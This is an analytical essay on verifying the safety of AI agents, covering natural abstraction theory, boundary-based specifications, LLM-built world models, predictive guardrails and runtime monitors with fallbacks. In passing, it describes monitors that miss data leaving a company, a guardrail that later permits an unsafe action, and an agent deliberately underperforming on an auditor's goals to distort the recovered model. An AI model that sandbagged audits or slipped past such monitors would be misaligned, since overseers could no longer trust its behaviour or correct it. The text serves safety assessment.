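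Limits of this kind work best for harm that has to pass through a channel the company controls. They can't protect a person's reputation or stop a reader from believing something false. The company could therefore replace the requirement that the assistant never mislead anyone with a narrower one it can enforce, such as that no email can lead to more than £20,000 in payments from the company's accounts before an independent check. That would guarantee a limit on payments, but the assistant could still mislead every customer it writes to.

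## Assessing theories that predict lawful structure outside physics

A payment cap works because somebody built it, and each new kind of harm needs another limit. A verifier's job would be much easier if software and societies had general laws that nobody had to build. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth has spent years on a theory that suggests such laws may exist. Its main claim, the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that complex systems have small summaries that capture their effects elsewhere, and that very different minds learn to use the same summaries. Temperature, for example, summarizes the motions of countless molecules.

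### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem (2021) is named after the game in which players whisper a message along a line. It concerns a chain of variables M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The variables could be the successive whispers in the game, or the states of successive layers of air around a hot toaster.

The argument uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. No step in the chain can add information about the original message, M₀, so the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ never rises as n grows. It can't fall below zero, so it must level off. After that, each step loses almost no information about M₀, and Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ support almost the same conclusions about it.

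Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, turned Wentworth's sketch into a full proof. Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the list of probabilities that Mₙ gives to each possible original message. This list contains everything Mₙ reveals about M₀, and they prove that it converges as the chain gets longer. In the limit,

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁).

So whatever information survives a long chain is held in a quantity that has stopped changing.

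For example, suppose each AI assistant in a line rewrites an instruction about an invoice for the next. The instruction gives a currency, pounds or euros, and says whether to pay now or hold the payment until the goods arrive. All four combinations are equally likely at the start. Every assistant copies the currency correctly but reverses "pay" and "hold" 10% of the time. After n rewrites, the pay-or-hold instruction is right with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2.

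| Rewrites | Chance that pay-or-hold is right | Bits about pay-or-hold | Bits about currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.531 | 1 |
| 5 | 66% | 0.079 | 1 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 | 1 |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001 | 1 |

The total levels off at 1 bit, all of it about the currency. But the other part of the message determines whether the company pays for goods that never arrive. After ten rewrites, an invoice that the company should hold has about a 45% chance of being marked for payment. The conserved summary in this chain is small and easy to measure, but it does not help prevent such payments.

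The equality may not hold exactly at any finite step. In one of Wentworth's examples, somebody cuts two new pieces of string to match an old one, throws the old one away, and repeats the process with each new piece. If every cut has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 mm, no two generations have exactly the same average length. But the average changes less and less, and after unlimited rounds it still gives the original length with a standard error of about 1 mm.

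### What the theorem offers a verifier

The theorem holds for every chain that meets its condition, so it can't rule out anything such a chain might do. Conservation of energy, by contrast, rules out a trolley reaching the bottom of a 5-metre track at 15 m/s.

The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the surviving summary. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix by the same three researchers, notes that the theorem still applies when a chain preserves everything. Wentworth had sometimes cited the theorem as evidence that summaries are small, but later conceded that this step relied on intuitions from physics. In a gas, collisions quickly scramble the details, so a few numbers are enough to summarize it. Software normally makes exact copies, so a file that passes through a thousand servers arrives with every byte intact, and the conserved summary is the whole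 file.

To calculate fₙ, an engineer needs the probabilities for every step of the chain. Those come from a world model, whose accuracy is what an assessor wants to establish. The calculation may also be too large, since a full list of probabilities for 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10^30 entries. Wentworth hopes to avoid this calculation by searching directly for quantities that are equal in two distant parts of a system. This is a sensible way to find candidate quantities. An engineer could measure one at several points in a program, then try to prove from the code that every step preserves it. The guarantee would then rest on that proof, and the Telephone Theorem would have helped only with the search.

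Chan and colleagues raise two further problems. First, information can survive in a form that nobody can use, such as a message scrambled by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Second, the theorem describes infinitely long chains, while most useful summaries matter only at moderate distances. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone nearby but not to anyone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted both points and later said that finite chains had proved harder to handle than expected.

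If each assistant in the line reversed the pay-or-hold instruction only 0.1% of the time, the instruction would still be right about 84% of the time after 200 rewrites, even though it would eventually be lost. A verifier needs to know the error rate per step, which the theorem doesn't provide. The condition also fails if an assistant halfway along the line asks the original sender to confirm, because lost information then comes back and the rewrites no longer form the required kind of chain.

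### Natural latents

Wentworth's later work doesn't need an infinite chain. In *What is it that makes the concept of "pencil" a good abstraction?*, he argues that information that survives over a distance also appears in many places. Any small patch of a turning gear is enough to work out how fast the whole gear is turning, but not how an atom far from that patch is vibrating. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove theorems based on this idea, with explicit bounds on the error.

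A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. A latent Λ is natural for two observations X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, at least approximately. It can be estimated from any sizeable region of the gas, and once it is known, observing the molecules in one region gives almost no further information about those in a distant one.

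The central theorem is that any latent Λ that satisfies mediation determines any latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. Both observations contain Λ′, and everything they have in common must go through Λ, so Λ must contain Λ′ as well. If the conditions hold only approximately,

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red.

The left side is the uncertainty about Λ′, in bits, that remains once Λ is known. On the right, ε_med is the information X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known, and ε_red is the larger of the two uncertainties about Λ′ that remain after seeing only X₁ or only X₂.

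Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin with an unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the majority result, heads or tails, in the first batch. The flips are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The second batch usually has the same majority as the first, so ε_red is small, at 0.058 bits. The bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

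This result addresses a difficulty verifiers face when a company writes a specification in its own concepts but a trained simulator represents the world in some other way that nobody can read. Suppose the company's model and the simulator make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and the latents in both satisfy mediation. If the company's concept is a natural latent, the simulator's latents are guaranteed to determine it, so a translation exists. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. The simulator might use X₁ or X₂ as its latent, so the concept has to be recoverable from either one.

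They acknowledge that someone still has to work out which words refer to which latents. The theorem also requires the two models to agree with each other, but not to match reality. If both omit the same way of moving money, the company's concept translates perfectly but the guarantee still fails.

Natural latents don't always exist, and they are easiest to find where software already keeps exact records. For example, the total the office assistant has paid out today can be read from either the payment service or the company's accounts. But whether an email misled a customer can't be determined from the email alone, because it also depends on what the customer already knew. The order the customer then places isn't enough to determine it either. Being misled therefore fails the redundancy condition for these two observations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a simulator represents it.

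The theory also requires a choice of what counts as X₁ and X₂. Chan and colleagues describe two particles that are always on the same side of a point. The particles' positions share information, but their centre of mass and the distance between them, which describe the particles equally well, may share none. Wentworth replies that physical interactions are local, which strongly favours dividing the world by place. This is a reasonable answer for gases and gears, but a company can divide its records by date, customer or account, and locality gives no reason to prefer any of these.

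### Error bounds and rare harm

An error measured in bits is an average, so it can be small even when a latent misses rare disasters. For a yes-or-no question, 0.12 bits of uncertainty allow an error rate of up to 6%. A one-in-a-million chance that an agent will erase an archive adds only about 0.00002 bits. A latent could therefore leave out the erasure and still have an error thousands of times smaller than the one in the coin example. An assessor should check separately how well a proposed latent identifies the harmful cases.

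The size of the error also matters in a long-running effort to extend the theory. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used "stochastic" natural latents, which the observations don't have to determine. These are easier to look for in data, but a verifier would prefer a deterministic latent, which can be computed from the observations. In August 2025 they published a proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too. Gillen and Harwood found that one step was wrong. They report in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* that the error in that step could be unlimited, although their numerical evidence suggested that the conclusion was true.

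In August 2026 Lorell proved it, using language models to write the proof in Lean. The deterministic latent's total error is at most 1,771 times the stochastic latent's, and later proofs have reduced this factor to 96, which is still large. With two yes-or-no observations, a constant latent has a total error of at most 1 bit, so the theorem adds nothing unless the stochastic latent's total error is below about 0.01 bits.

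### Experiments so far

Wentworth describes the natural abstraction hypothesis as mainly a claim about the world that needs testing, but Chan and colleagues found few experiments that had done so. Wentworth and a colleague tried to calculate the natural abstractions of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple fixed rules, and reported in 2022 that this "basically did not work". A similar calculation on a neural network that generates images worked well. Neither experiment had a full write-up at the time. For software, the failure matters more than the success, because the Game of Life is a program whose rules are fully known. But a single failed attempt doesn't show that the task is impossible.

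The evidence on whether different systems learn the same concepts is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell point out that children learn new words from a few examples, and that researchers can often merge separately trained neural networks. But Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations.

### Boundaries as a safety specification

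A verifier also needs a specification of which outcomes to forbid. One proposal starts from the boundaries that living things maintain. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) defines a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its surroundings. Its examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Critch means a real feature of the world, not just a social norm or an arbitrary constraint.

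Critch introduced the idea of boundaries to fill a gap in bargaining theory, where the standard solutions depend on what each side gets if talks fail. Suppose two people can share £100 if they agree, but get £20 and £40 if they don't. If both care only about the amount of money, the Nash bargaining solution gives each of them their fallback plus half of the remaining £40, so they get £40 and £60. If the second person can credibly threaten to destroy the first one's £20, the split becomes £30 and £70. The fallbacks are a stable starting point only if something protects them, and Critch argues that boundaries, such as the walls of a home, do this.

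Jan Kulveit objected that biologists and neuroscientists had studied such boundaries for years. Critch agreed but said the idea was missing from economics and game theory. The older research supports the claim that cells and bodies have real boundaries, but it provides less evidence about where a company or a customer's private life begins.

Dalrymple applied the idea to verification in a 2022 plan called the Open Agency Architecture. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, the idea underlies the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, one of the plan's four hypotheses. The hypothesis holds that possible histories of the world can be scored on a set of features simple enough for people to understand, where zero means no violation and lower scores are worse. It also holds that humanity will very probably avoid an existential catastrophe if every score stays near zero, and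 that keeping them there is feasible with available science. *Safety First* explains the hope that preventing catastrophe is separate from, and easier than, getting AI to give people everything they want.

Dalrymple suggests using boundary violations as the features. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* quotes him as expecting a specification based on them to protect people from violence and pandemics but not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. This narrow scope is an advantage because the specification doesn't have to define a good life.

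For this to work, a world model must identify boundaries and recognise when something violates them. A common mathematical definition uses a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once their values are known, make the inside of a system independent of the outside. But a fraudulent email reaches its reader through the eyes, which are part of the blanket, so the fraud can succeed while the independence condition holds perfectly. Consent causes a similar problem, since a surgeon with consent and an attacker both cut through skin. Critch's examples of social boundaries include a rule about asking permission, so a specification would need to define valid permission, including whether a deceived person can give it.

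The features must also cover every likely route to catastrophe. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* argues that no finite set of rules would ensure humanity's safety, and that following only a rule against interfering with others' boundaries could lead to a dystopia. The first claim is too strong, because Dalrymple's hypothesis asks only for a high probability of safety, which a finite list might achieve. The worry about boundaries is more convincing. For instance, AI companies could outbid people for food and land without crossing anyone's physical or digital boundaries. Engineers could add a feature for access to food, but they would still have to look for other omissions. Such a case refutes a particular list but not the hypothesis, which claims only that some adequate list exists. Accepting the hypothesis is therefore no evidence that a particular list is adequate.

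Whether a safety proof is feasible depends on whose boundary violations the specification covers. An AI that does nothing violates no boundaries, but people would still attack each other and spread diseases. Preventing that means changing what people do, and a proof of success would need a reliable model of their behaviour. A specification that covers only the AI's own violations is much less demanding. For the office assistant, it could forbid access to accounts and files the assistant has no authority to touch, and an operating system can enforce that restriction.

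An assessor who receives a boundary specification should ask for its list of boundaries and its definition of consent, then pay people to devise a disaster that leaves every score at zero. One plausible omission refutes the list, as it would an engineer's list of a tool's possible outcomes, but finding none doesn't prove the list complete.

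## Testing a world model before relying on its proofs

A boundary specification, like any other, needs a world model that shows which actions lead to violations. Where no tested law or enforced rule constrains the environment, someone has to write that model or fit it to data for each new situation. Writing every model by hand would take too long, so some researchers have asked language models to do it.

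*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests how faithful such world models are. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, had to turn written descriptions of games, dilemmas over scarce resources or authority, and situations in which cultural norms matter into formal games. Each formal game lists the players, the possible states, each player's available actions, the probabilities of what happens next, and what each player observes. The study covers 410 world models.

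Djaffal and colleagues checked the world models in three ways. A mechanical check tested whether a model ran and was consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to 1. A structural check compared it with a reference model the researchers had written. The third check used an automated checklist of things the model should or shouldn't contain.

The clearest results come from nine games with known rules. Each language model tried each game three times, which produced 135 world models. All 135 passed the checklist and 134 passed the mechanical check, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The structural check gives each model an F1 score, which combines its coverage (the share of the reference's structure that it reproduces) with its precision (the share of its own structure that the reference justifies):

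F1 = 2 × coverage × precision / (coverage + precision).

A model that reproduces the whole reference but is half invention scores 0.67. The mean score was 0.366 and the median was 0.178.

The reference is only one reasonable way to formalise a game, so these scores don't mean that four-fifths of the models were wrong. A model that splits "invoice received" into "received" and "read" may describe the same situation and still score lower. One of the researchers' own hand-written test models scored only 0.68, which they put down to its finer detail. They also found all five language models tended to score badly on the same games, probably because those games allow several formalisations.

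Some of the differences, however, were simply mistakes. In a game with two bid levels, Claude Opus 5 invented a scale from 0 to 3, although the task prohibited inventing bids, and expanded the game to 101 states. An exact match is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparison stops three steps into the game.

### Missing outcomes and invented ones

The F1 score penalizes missing and invented structure alike, but they affect a safety proof differently. Missing structure can void the guarantee, as can an outcome missing from the lists behind the log-based certificate. If the proof has to hold for every outcome, an invented outcome only makes the proof harder to find.

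Invented outcomes can still lead to false assurances when a proof concerns probabilities. Suppose one reply in ten to a certain kind of email is fraudulent. A language model building the world model adds an imaginary harmless reply, gives it a probability of 50%, and halves the probabilities of the others. The chance of fraud in the world model is now 5%, so a verifier can correctly prove from it that the chance is below 6%, although the actual chance is 10%.

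Omissions were the main problem in the open-ended situations, which are closer to an office assistant's work. Four of the five language models covered, on average, between 21% and 38% of the reference. Claude Opus 5 covered 72%, but more than half of what it included had no counterpart in the reference. These percentages are rough because the researchers built the references from their own lists of what a world model should contain.

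Details that ought to be irrelevant also changed the models. One scenario concerns an anonymous complaint about a manager, made without evidence. Llama 3.3 produced a model with a two-step path from evidence to punishment when the description placed the scenario in India, but the path ran through a chain of 16 states when the setting was "USA (Native American)". Djaffal and colleagues have not established that this is bias, but a verifier could reach different conclusions about due process from the two models.

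A company can use such disagreements by generating several world models of the same situation, listing every outcome that appears in some but not others, and asking someone who knows the business which of these are possible. Language models may all leave out the same outcome, so the company should also check that the world model allows every incident in the company's records.

### Accuracy on the actions an agent chooses

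We can test a model fitted to data by checking how well it predicts new data, but good average accuracy isn't enough if an agent uses the model to choose its actions. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 plans, each with a 5% chance of causing harm. The model predicts this correctly for 990 of them and predicts no risk for the other ten. Its average error is only 0.05 percentage points, but an agent that picks the plan with the lowest predicted risk will always pick one of the ten.

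*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that makes the same kind of mistake. The robot trains mostly in the main corridor, then finds a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the training data contained none of the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the verifier to mark such routes as uncertified until the robot has enough data about them. An assessor should measure a model's accuracy on the actions that the finished agent prefers, especially those rare in the training data.

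### Predictions as a guardrail

Some developers use a world model to warn an agent about each action before it acts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested whether this helps. They ran four agents on digital office work and simulated household tasks in three setups: without predictions, with a world model the agent could ask for advice, and with a guardrail that checked the agent's actions and blocked those it predicted to be too risky. In the main tests, the same language model both chose the actions and predicted their consequences.

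Advice made little difference to safety in the office tasks, lowering the score slightly for two agents and raising it slightly for the others. The veto raised the score for all four, but in the household tasks it helped only one:

| Agent's language model | Office safety score, no predictions → veto | Office task completion, no predictions → veto | Household tasks completed safely, no predictions → veto |
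|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The office scores run from 0 to 100. The veto also made the models process about six times as much text in those tasks.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven models on recorded runs. Each model had to predict whether the next action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule, looking up to six actions ahead in the office tasks and three in the household ones. The important measure is recall, the share of risky actions that a model catches. If 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, a model that flags no actions is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

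Several models' recall, the share of risky actions they caught, fell sharply after the first step, while their accuracy stayed fairly stable. But recall recovered at later steps in some household tests, and Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate environments for agents, kept fairly steady recall when it judged later actions directly. Predicting further ahead is harder partly because the predictor has to foresee what the agent will do as well as whether it will be risky. The drop in recall is still a problem for a company that wants a warning several steps before an irreversible payment.

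Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the content of the predictions mattered by replacing the explanations given to the Qwen agent with unrelated text. The agent's safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, and its task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The underlying judgement of whether each action was risky stayed the same and could still block the action, so these results don't show that the predictions were useless.

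A more telling test reverses that judgement as well, so that the guardrail allows what the world model classed as dangerous and blocks what it classed as safe. The safety score was then 90.1, higher than with the real predictions, but task completion fell to 13.7. The guardrail probably blocked most ordinary work, leaving the agent little opportunity to break rules. A high safety score is therefore weak evidence that the world model behind it is accurate. Assessors should ask for the same test with reversed predictions before accepting a high safety score, and should read every safety score alongside the completion score.

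Correct predictions about single actions weren't enough either. When the researchers ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and reported the actual result, the Qwen agent scored 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions.

In one household run, a guardrail allowed an unsafe action that it had earlier blocked. The agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching the strip off, but the simulation didn't allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model this time rated the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, even though the strip was still on. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check.

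### Recovering a world model from the agent

An agent that copes with many different tasks must have learned something about how its environment works, so the agent itself is another possible source for a world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a precise version of this in *General agents contain world models*. Their proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see the current state, the probabilities of moving between states never change, and there is a route from every state to every other.

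The agent receives goals that consist of up to n sub-goals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. Assume that its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ of the probability P of every transition between states, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The proof uses either-or goals. For example, an auditor could tell the agent to try an action 100 times and choose at the start whether to aim for a certain result at most 30 times or more than 30 times. A competent agent chooses the more likely goal. The auditor can estimate how often the action produces the result by changing the number 30 and finding where the agent's choice switches.

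The estimate is good for common events but poor for rare ones. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points if P is 50%. If P is one in a million, the bound is about 0.00015, which is 150 times P, so the recovered model could give the event a probability of zero. To reduce the bound to one in a million, the agent would have to handle sequences of about 2.2 million sub-goals. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not have learned about every rare transition. They also prove that an agent can pursue immediate results perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

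The experiment used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful. The recovered models still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, and to agents that are competent only at goals with two sub-goals. It also shows that recovery fails when the goals concern only what the agent observes and every state looks the same, because the best choices then don't depend on the probabilities. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers a model from an agent's internal estimates of how much reward each action will bring, and suggests auditing tools as future work.

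The recovered model would be easy to audit for an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, because it would be a table of 2,000 probabilities and an assessor could test any of them. An office has no such list of states. The theorem also requires a route from every state to every other, and an office doesn't meet that condition because an archive erased without a backup can't be restored. The theorem therefore doesn't cover irreversible actions like this one, which matter most for safety.

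Another obstacle is that calculating the bound is circular. The bound depends on δ, which compares the agent with the best possible agent. Calculating the best possible agent's performance requires an accurate model of the environment, which is what the auditor was trying to obtain. An agent could also distort the estimate by deliberately doing badly on the auditor's goals.

A recovered model could still help show what needs checking. If the office assistant consistently chooses actions as though the "consolidate" command deletes files, but the engineers modeled it as merging duplicates, someone should read the command's code to check what it does.

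### The case for an overapproximation

The main defence of proofs about imperfect models is that a model doesn't have to be exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not its exact value. A proof can rely on that prediction if it is true.

Let R be the set of outcomes an action can really have, and M the set the model allows. If R lies inside M and every outcome in M is acceptable, then every outcome in R is acceptable. This holds no matter how many impossible outcomes M includes.

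Ammann applies the idea to screening DNA. Predicting how ill a new virus would make a particular person would take an impossible amount of measurement and computing. But to show that the virus can't infect people, it might be enough to check whether any of its proteins could let it into human cells by interacting with a protein on their surface. Ammann accepts that this test would also reject some useful gene therapies. The test still needs reliable predictions of how proteins interact, and it covers only viral infection, while DNA can also be dangerous in other ways, such as by encoding a bacterial toxin.

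A model can work very well without being an overapproximation. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was hard to model, so the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot could beat most human players, but nobody has proved a limit on the approximation's error, so a safety proof couldn't use the approximation as it stands.

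Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. In an example that Ammann quotes, engineers verified that software aboard the Perseverance Mars lander would run as designed. This didn't guarantee that the lander would land safely, or even that the software would survive a short circuit. Dickson is right that a verifier can't establish that R lies inside M. But the claim that R lies inside M is much weaker than the claim that the model is accurate, and for some systems people can test the weaker claim thoroughly.

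Dickson also argues that proofs about the world would need detailed and complete data about its starting state. Overapproximation handles this objection better. If a sensor can only narrow a car's speed to between 19 and 21 m/s, the proof can assume 21. If the brakes slow the car at 4 m/s², the required stopping distance is then about 55 metres, up from 50 metres at 20 m/s.

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich raises a harder problem in a comment that Ammann also quotes. He argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because that would require a perfect measure of one's own ignorance. Engineers can widen a model to allow for what they don't know, but they can't tell how much to widen it for possibilities that haven't occurred to them. For example, an engineer who hasn't thought of the outside contractor on the staff mailing list won't add "the email leaves the company" to the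 list of outcomes, and will believe the list is complete.

Dietterich's objection is too strong as a universal claim. The PocketFlow proof covers every action that the language model could propose, including those nobody has imagined. Engineers can always make a world model broad enough by allowing anything to happen, but this only helps if the safety proof still holds. The practical form of the objection is that for many tasks the proof won't hold under such a broad model.

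### When a wide model permits nothing useful

A verifier can approve fewer actions when the world model allows more possible outcomes. Suppose an assistant's total risk of causing serious harm must not exceed 5% a day. It may send 200 emails a day if the modeller can show that each has at most a 0.025% chance of causing such harm. If the modeller can show only that the chance is at most 1% per email, the assistant may send five. If the modeller can say only that recipients might do anything, the upper bound is 100% and the assistant may send none.

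Payment caps avoid this problem because a company that pays someone £100 loses at most £100, whatever the recipient does with it. But a model that allows every possible response from the recipient is useless when the damage depends entirely on that response, as it does when an email misleads someone.

If a world model allows a wide enough range of behavior, even doing nothing can be unsafe. Suppose the specification requires that no customer is hurt by a faulty product, and the assistant is deciding whether to send a recall notice. If the model allows customers to do anything, some could be hurt whether or not the assistant sends the notice. No policy then meets the specification, so the verifier can't approve any.

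An assessor should therefore test a supposed overapproximation in two ways. The first is to search for real outcomes that the model rules out. The second is to give the verified agent a typical week of tasks and count how many it is allowed to complete. A developer who widens the model to fix a failure in the first test should then repeat the second.

### Checking assumptions while the agent runs

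Some assumptions can't be checked before deployment. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2016) explains that nobody can check an assumption about the environment until that environment is known. The usual remedy is to add a monitor that checks such assumptions while the system runs.

ModelPlex is a method for deriving such monitors for vehicles and robots from the verified model and proving that they check it correctly. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) describes how the monitor compares the previous sensor readings with the current ones at regular intervals to check whether the model allows the change. Suppose that in the model, a car under full braking slows by at least 4 m/s². If the car's speed drops from 20 m/s to only 18.4 m/s in half a second, the change doesn't fit the model, which allows a speed of at most 18 m/s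 by then. The system then switches to a safe fallback. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes a monitor between the controller and the motors that can block a decision that doesn't fit the model before the machine acts on it.

The same check is simple to add to an office assistant. After each tool call, a monitor can compare the result with those the model lists as possible and halt the assistant if none match. But the monitor can check only what it measures. When the assistant emails private data to the staff mailing list with the contractor on it, the mail server reports a successful delivery. The model lists that result as possible, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the data has left the company.

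Engineers often can't list everything in a system's surroundings, let alone predict how it will all behave. *Introspective Environment Modeling* (Seshia, 2019) therefore proposes analysing the system itself to work out what it needs to assume about its surroundings. The system's own sensors must be able to check that assumption quickly. Any violation should also occur well before the system becomes unsafe, so that it has time to react.

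Seshia's example is a self-driving car travelling at 20 m/s beside a lane of slow traffic, where any of five cars might pull out in front of it. Seshia takes the braking distance as 40 metres and concludes that the self-driving car can avoid a collision if the nearest of the five drifts sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next at less than 0.5 m/s. The other three are still too far ahead to matter. The car's sensors can measure these speeds many times a second, and the car never has to predict what the other drivers intend.

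Even this small example contains an error. Seshia allows the car 2 seconds to stop, but a car that brakes steadily from 20 m/s and stops in 40 metres takes 4 seconds. With lanes 3 metres wide and cars 2 metres wide, each in the middle of its lane, the gap between neighbours is 1 metre. The second neighbour could drift at 0.3 m/s, which the assumption allows, and cross that gap before the car had stopped. A monitor would report no violation. Seshia calls the manual reasoning tedious and wants algorithms to derive such assumptions, which would help prevent such errors.

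By Seshia's standards, "the supplier's bank details match our register" is a good assumption for the office assistant because software can check it before the payment is sent. "The recipient won't forward this email" is a bad assumption because the company usually can't observe whether it holds, and by the time it fails, the information has already been disclosed.

### Fallbacks and irreversible harm

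A monitor needs something safe to switch to. In a design called black-box simplex, which Ammann recommends, a capable but unpredictable controller works alongside a simple, cautious one. The verifier has to prove only that the system will spend the next couple of steps in states from which the cautious controller can recover, not that everything the capable controller might do is safe. If the system might leave those states during those steps, the cautious controller takes over.

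An office assistant could work this way as long as its actions wait in a queue. It might prepare payments and draft emails, with a fallback that cancels everything pending. No fallback can retrieve a sent email, so the verifier has to approve each email before it is sent.

The monitor and the fallback together must be faster than the harm:

time to detect the failed assumption + time to complete the fallback < time until the harm is irreversible.

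If the monitor checks the company's accounts every hour and freezing them takes a minute, the system can stop a payment that the bank holds for a day but not one that clears in ten seconds.

If the first sign of a wrong model is the harm itself, no monitor can react fast enough to prevent it. Suppose the engineers model the "consolidate" command as merging duplicates, but it actually erases the archive. The monitor will correctly report an unexpected result, but only after the archive is gone. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) states that, in cars and robots, a fallback can recover from a violation if the system can still discard or instantly undo the action that caused it, such as a command that hasn't yet reached the motors. By the time a sensor measures a physical effect, it is too late to discard the action.

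The delay is longer when the model predicts probabilities. Suppose a model gives an action a 0.1% chance of causing irreversible harm, and the true figure is 1%. The first harm will come after about 100 uses on average. But even if the model were right, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one harm in 100 uses, so a monitor designed to avoid false alarms would wait for a second harm before raising an alarm.

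Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, proposes treating safety as a continuing control task, which involves looking for anomalies and near misses while the system is in use and redesigning it in response. This suits hazards that give some warning, such as a supplier whose invoices start to look odd. It offers less protection against an action whose first failure is irreversible, because there may be no near miss beforehand.

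An irreversible action needs evidence beforehand that the proof's assumptions hold, or a delay during which the action can still be undone. If a developer relies on a monitor instead, an assessor can deliberately break an assumption in a test system and check whether the fallback finishes before the harm would have occurred.
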